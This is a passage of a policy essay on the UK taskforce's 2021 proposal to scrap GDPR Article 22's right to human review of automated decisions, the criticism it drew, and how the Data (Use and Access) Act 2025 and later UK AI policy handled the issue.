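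Several critics thought the taskforce had misunderstood what the reviewer is for. In Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections*, Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the Barcelona algorithm-auditing firm Eticas, accepted that people sometimes reintroduce bias when they intervene, and put this down to bad practice. But she said human oversight is "mainly about accountability and liability", because the reviewer represents the organisation that must take responsibility. This is a strong reply, because even a reviewer who is no more accurate than the machine gives the refused applicant someone who has to hear her case, and makes it harder for the lender to blame its software.

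The lawyer Jamie Susskind made a similar point in *TIGRR Warning*, a post on the information law blog Panopticon. He wrote that Article 22 exists to remedy "a deficit in accountability", and that removing it would arguably make the deficit worse. He also found the data chapter muddled. He could not tell how people could have more control over data that also flowed more freely, or whether the taskforce saw consent as the problem or the solution. It also puzzled him that the taskforce wanted to judge data use by its legitimacy while attacking Article 5, which requires legitimate purposes. Data trusts could answer part of this, since a trust might release more data on terms its members had chosen, but the taskforce had hardly developed the idea and offered no answer to the Article 5 problem.

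The Open Rights Group was much angrier. It imagined a company claiming a debt based on an automated decision that nobody could understand, and it recalled the A-level results of 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had proposed. The group claimed that Article 22 was the "only safeguard" between students and an unfair denial of a university place. This goes too far, because the government abandoned the algorithm's grades after street protests by students, and individual reviews under Article 22 had little to do with it. The episode does show how much harm an automated system can do when it makes many important decisions at once.

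The group's other example was the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the government resigned after a report on discriminatory automated fraud checks. A right to review does little for people who don't know that a machine has flagged them, as the Science and Technology Committee had also noticed. Uber drivers' cases are better evidence that the article is useful. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, later reported that workers had relied on Article 22 to challenge abusive practices, including Uber's facial recognition checks. Computer Weekly also noted that a Dutch court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers after automated dismissals, although this was a default judgment, given because Uber didn't defend the case.

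Trade unions also objected. Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect told Computer Weekly that scrapping Article 22 could be a "green-light" for more automated processing and profiling. In March 2021, the TUC had called for giving every worker the right to have a human manager review decisions made by AI. The taskforce met the TUC but still recommended removing Article 22.

The government consulted on the proposal in the autumn. In the New Statesman article *Will Brexit make us more vulnerable to AI decision-making?*, Dunn (2021) doubted that removal would help British companies compete. Dunn argued that if the United States and the EU imposed accountability rules on the largest technology firms, those rules would reach Britain anyway, and that stronger protection might increase confidence in British services. BCS, the professional body for IT, supported the consultation in general but wanted to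 keep human review. Sam de Silva, who chaired its group of specialist lawyers, questioned whether the right belonged in the GDPR, since software can make a "life-changing decision" about someone without using their personal data. That is a better reason to move Article 22 than any the taskforce gave, but it implies a wider right that would also cover decisions made without personal data.

Support for outright removal was harder to find. Johnson welcomed the report as a whole. The trade association techUK later praised the government's milder reforms in *Plans to reform the UK's data protection regime represent an important evolution*, partly because they would help preserve data sharing with the EU. Neither Freeman nor his co-authors seem to have replied publicly to the criticism of the data chapter. The closest thing to an answer is the chapter's own statement that any reform must "of course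 continue to ensure that privacy is protected".

### The cost of losing data adequacy

Marshall's warning about data adequacy soon became more pressing. EU member states voted for the adequacy decision for Britain on 17 June 2021, the day after the report came out, and the European Commission adopted it on 28 June. The decision would expire after four years, and *What is Next for GDPR in the UK* (2021), an article by another law firm, Kingsley Napley, explained that the Commission could revisit it sooner if Britain eroded its protections. In a cautious written answer on 28 June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection* (2021), the data minister, John Whittingdale, said the government would consider the taskforce's report and "continue to operate a high-quality regime".

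The legal standard for adequacy is "essential equivalence", which leaves some room for difference, so Britain might have kept its adequacy decision after changing Article 22 alone. Replacing the whole UK GDPR, loosening Article 5 and ending human review all at once would have been much riskier. Estelle Massé of the digital rights group Access Now told Computer Weekly that she suspected a "power play", in which Britain would secure adequacy first, then diverge and leave the EU with the hard decision to withdraw it.

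In ITPro's *UK government to consider gutting GDPR rules*, Sian Stephens of the law firm Payne Hicks Beach said a new framework could make it easier to share data with countries such as the United States, Australia and Singapore. But JMW thought the government could do much of what it wanted, including making new data agreements, within the existing GDPR.

The firm also expected divergence to impose a double burden on companies with European customers, which would still have to obey the EU's version of the law. If a quarter of our lender's applicants lived in Germany, it would still have to do about 50 reviews a year for them, or 17 hours' work. Ending review for everyone else would save it 50 hours, but it would have to run two procedures and still keep a trained reviewer. JMW thought most such companies would simply keep following the EU rules.

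## What became of the proposals

Johnson praised the TIGRR report but did not accept any specific proposal in it. In his letter to the three MPs, which the government released at the launch, he called their ideas "a valuable template" and promised to consult widely and then respond. He gave the follow-up work to Lord Frost, who had negotiated Britain's trade deal with the EU and was to set up a Brexit Opportunities Unit.

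Frost (2021) replied on 16 September, promising to revoke the port services regulation when Parliament had time and to review the EU ban on selling in imperial measures. On data, he repeated almost word for word the taskforce's view that EU law overwhelmed people with its complexity, and that Britain could give them more control while letting data flow more freely. He presented a consultation called "Data: a new direction", which had opened six days earlier, as the government's answer to recommendations 7.1 and 7.2. He promised only rules "more proportionate and less burdensome" than the GDPR. His section on data did not commit the government to replacing the UK GDPR or mention Article 22.

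### The consultation on Article 22

Statewatch's reply to the consultation shows that question 1.5.17 was about removing Article 22 and named the taskforce as the source of the idea.

The ICO opposed removing the article. The law firm HSF Kramer (2021) reported that Elizabeth Denham used her final speech as Information Commissioner to call the plans for it a "step backwards". The ICO's *Response to DCMS consultation “Data: a new direction”* (2021) argued that the economic benefits of digital growth depend on people trusting organisations enough to share their data. This is a good reply to the taskforce, which wanted more data for AI, because people may share less if they fear automated decisions they can't challenge. Public Law Project, a legal charity, also objected to removing the article, though it welcomed a separate plan to make public bodies disclose their automated systems.

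Ministers dropped the proposal in June 2022, in the response to the consultation *Data: a new direction*. The government had received 2,924 replies, and the "vast majority" of those who answered the question about this proposal opposed it. They called human review a key safeguard, and some feared that removing it would damage Britain's reputation as a trustworthy place to automate decisions.

The government published no count for the question, and not all the replies were independent. Statewatch, for example, adapted its answer from an Open Rights Group briefing. The reasons respondents gave are therefore better evidence than the size of the majority. The replies also partly supported the taskforce, because respondents found the word "solely" confusing and did not know how much human involvement took a decision outside the article.

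The taskforce's argument about training data had less support. Most respondents saw no need to loosen the rules on using personal data to train AI, and said that existing law already let organisations experiment. They were more positive about data trusts. About three-quarters of those with a view on "data intermediaries", the broader category that includes trusts, thought they had potential. Respondents were split on whether government should help create intermediaries, and ministers made no immediate plans to change the legal grounds on which they could operate.

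Ministers also decided to keep the UK GDPR, whose main elements they described as sound. The law would allow solely automated decisions, rather than prohibiting them with exceptions, and give people a right to specific safeguards. Big Brother Watch's *Response to data law “reform” plans* (2022) still accused the government of intending to rip up hard-won rights.

### What replaced Article 22

Turning this decision into law took three years and three bills. The Conservative government introduced a Data Protection and Digital Information Bill in July 2022 and replaced it with a second version in March 2023. That version fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Labour then introduced its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

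Section 80 of the Act replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. As before, the rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

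For most personal data, an organisation may now take such decisions by machine even if none of the old exceptions applies. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, and it can't rely on the new ground that the same Act created for a list of approved public purposes, such as preventing crime.

In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decisions it has taken about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The safeguards apply to every significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data, whatever the legal ground. Police and other law enforcement bodies have their own version of these rules. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

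The old restriction still applies to special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A significant decision that uses such data can be left to a machine only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The Act therefore does little for medicine, which was probably the taskforce's best case for change. A hospital that wanted a program to discharge skin patients without a doctor would face much the same obstacle as in 2021.

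The change makes little difference to an applicant who is refused a loan because of a mistake in her credit file. Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* lists access to credit among the significant effects in the regulator's draft guidance. Her lender no longer has to show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, but it must still let her send in her bank statement and have a person look at it if she asks. The lender will still do 200 reviews a year.

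Organisations that struggled to use the old exceptions gain more. Suppose an employer wants a program to reject 4,500 of 5,000 job applicants. Under Article 22, it had to argue that the automated decision was necessary for a contract, or ask for explicit consent from people who could hardly refuse. It can now rely on its legitimate interests, provided it offers the safeguards. If 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews will take 30 hours of staff time.

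The Act thus resembles the taskforce's fallback option. Parliament kept the GDPR and permitted more automated decisions, but it refused to make the change the taskforce cared about most, which was to end human review.

### The powers left to ministers

The Act lets ministers declare, through later regulations, whether a type of decision has meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. An article in the Law Gazette had criticised a similar power in the Conservatives' bill, warning that a minister could declare that an algorithm grading exams or excluding people from benefits had no significant effect. It had also objected that ministers could amend or remove the safeguards.

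Parliament barred ministers from amending Article 22C, though they can add to its safeguards and specify what fails to satisfy them. They can also still narrow the range of decisions the article covers if both Houses approve. Anyone subject to a decision outside that range would then lose the right to a review.

### Guidance, data reuse and adequacy

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The law firm Boys & Maughan reports in *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that all the Act's data protection provisions were in force by 19 June.

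The guidance has taken longer. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May. The privacy law blog Inside Privacy quotes the regulator's summary of the change: "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The ICO will withdraw the previous version only once the new one is final, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Companies have therefore spent most of a year under a new law with only a draft to explain it. Lawyers complained in 2021 that the GDPR left firms unsure what to do, and the reform has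 probably made that worse for now.

The taskforce also got some of what it wanted on Article 5 and the reuse of data. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the Act gives organisations "significantly more latitude" to reuse personal data for training AI. It calls this and the new rules on automated decisions the biggest departure from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Parliament made the change even though most respondents in 2021 had seen no need for one.

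Britain has so far kept its data adequacy. The government said in 2022 that it was "perfectly possible and reasonable" to expect this, because the EU does not require identical rules. The European Commission extended its 2021 decision by six months to assess the new Act, and in December 2025 renewed it until December 2031. Marshall's warning may still have been right about the taskforce's plan. The Commission approved a law that kept the UK GDPR and human review, so its decision is only weak evidence of how it would have treated that plan.

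### Proportionality and sandboxes

The taskforce's clearest influence was on the better regulation consultation of July 2021. In the UK government's *UK to seize Brexit opportunities and unleash innovation* (2021), ministers called the consultation "an initial response" to TIGRR and credited the taskforce with both the proportionality principle and the wider use of sandboxes. "One in, two out" had more than one source. Frost pointed out that the Penrose Review, a report on competition policy by another Conservative MP, had also recommended offsetting new rules.

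Later documents are harder to trace to TIGRR. The government's AI white paper of March 2023 set five broad principles, including safety, fairness and a way to challenge decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them without a new law. This approach is close to what the taskforce wanted for regulation in general, but it also fitted the government's other digital policies, so the similarity is weak evidence of TIGRR's influence.

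The same month, Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in the *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) that his advice on digital technologies "complements" the TIGRR report and two government strategies. He shared the report's view that regulators have too little reason to take risks. He recommended that several regulators jointly run an AI sandbox, to open within six months, and share what they learned with the wider market. He mentioned "scaleboxes" as a possible addition.

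Vallance's design was better than the taskforce's in one respect, because the regulators would commit to a joint decision on rules or licences at the end of each trial. A company that had tested an AI diagnostic tool would therefore not leave the sandbox with approval from one regulator and no decision from another. The joint service that opened in April 2024 was more modest, with four regulators advising firms but relaxing no rules.

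Labour has continued in the same direction. It set up a Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024 to speed up approvals for new technologies, including AI in healthcare. A year later it asked for views on an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies would test AI products while the government temporarily changed or suspended particular rules. Both resemble TIGRR's proposals, but sandboxes existed before the taskforce, and Vallance, who became Labour's science minister in 2024, is a more likely source for a Labour policy than three Conservative MPs. The data regulator is at an earlier stage, having found a statutory sandbox "feasible", according to a headline in Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

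### Freeman as science minister

Freeman became science minister in September 2021, while Frost was replying to the taskforce. He resigned in July 2022 as Johnson's government collapsed, returned that October under Rishi Sunak and left in November 2023. His responsibilities included AI and the Intellectual Property Office, which brought him into a dispute about a different kind of data.

Developers train generative AI on huge numbers of books, songs and pictures. Text and data mining means copying material so that software can find patterns in it. British copyright law allowed this without the owner's permission only for non-commercial research. In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced a plan to allow it for any purpose, including commercial AI.

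In a Commons debate in February 2023, Freeman said that he and the culture minister Julia Lopez had agreed not to proceed with the plan. He said it had met "a huge response" that officials should have picked up before the announcement. He did not reject the whole idea, because researchers in the life sciences had told the government they often could not find out whom to ask for permission. But he wanted creators to be able to refuse, to license their work and to receive fair payment. He also said ministers should make sure they were "not just talking to the same people" when they consulted. That lesson also applied to the taskforce, which listed no privacy group among the organisations it met.

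Vallance disagreed with him within weeks. He urged the government to enable text and data mining "for any purpose", including on copyrighted material, and to enforce copyright on an AI system's output rather than its training data. He feared that restricting training data would put Britain at a disadvantage.

Two years later Freeman described his role more boldly. In *We can harness AI without sacrificing creative industries*, an article for The Times, Freeman (2025) wrote that the AI industry had lobbied him in 2022 to "wave through" these freedoms and that he had refused. However, he had told the Commons in 2023 that the proposals came out after he left the government, when the Intellectual Property Office had published them on 28 June 2022, nine days before he resigned. He may have opposed the plan privately and lost the argument. His part in stopping it after he returned to government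 is much better documented.

His position on copyright doesn't formally contradict the TIGRR report, because copyright protects works and data protection law protects people. But both raise a similar question about whether a developer may take material first and discover its value later. The taskforce wanted the law to make this easier for personal data, while Freeman wanted developers to get permission and pay for songs and novels. A songwriter whose lyrics helped to train a model would therefore have had more say than a patient whose records did. Data trusts might have narrowed the gap if the taskforce had developed the idea. Unlike patients, the creative industries were also well organised, and Freeman valued their contribution at over £130 billion a year.

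Freeman was more consistent about regulation as a way to attract business. In the 2023 debate he said he did not believe there was "a huge dividend" in scrapping all the rules Britain had inherited from the EU, though he wanted to clear out "dead wood" such as a requirement that coffee machines switch off after 30 minutes. He said the opportunity lay in writing new frameworks for fields such as AI, self-driving vehicles, nutraceuticals and satellites, all of which had featured in his work around the taskforce. By 2025 he thought Britain might earn more as an international centre for AI rules than as a home for the companies that build AI. He gave no figures, and it is hard to see how legal and standards work alone could earn so much.

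### An AI bill after international agreement

Ministers now worry that writing rules early could drive AI companies away. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but as of December 2026 there is no AI bill or timetable for one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree common principles first.

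Burnham set out four of these on 30 November. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage them, and AI must serve good ends. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His main concern was AI that could improve itself without human direction, which is very different from the loan and benefit decisions covered by Article 22. The prime minister suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript published by the committee member Liam Byrne in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

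A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law that would make independent testing compulsory. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports his argument that the United States and China dominate the development of advanced AI and that Britain could lose access to it by acting alone. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Freeman's view is nearly the opposite, that good rules written early attract companies. His argument is probably stronger for self-driving cars, which a company must test on some country's roads, than for an AI model, which an American company can decline to offer in Britain.

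Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked in September for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to each system's risks. This is the risk part of the Proportionality Principle, which the committee used to argue for more regulation. The government's reply in November stressed the role of existing regulators.

Ministers have nevertheless sought new powers by another route. In October they proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause does not directly contradict Reynolds, because it would allow the government to test models without requiring it to test every one. But a company that would withdraw its models from Britain over compulsory testing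 might dislike the clause almost as much.
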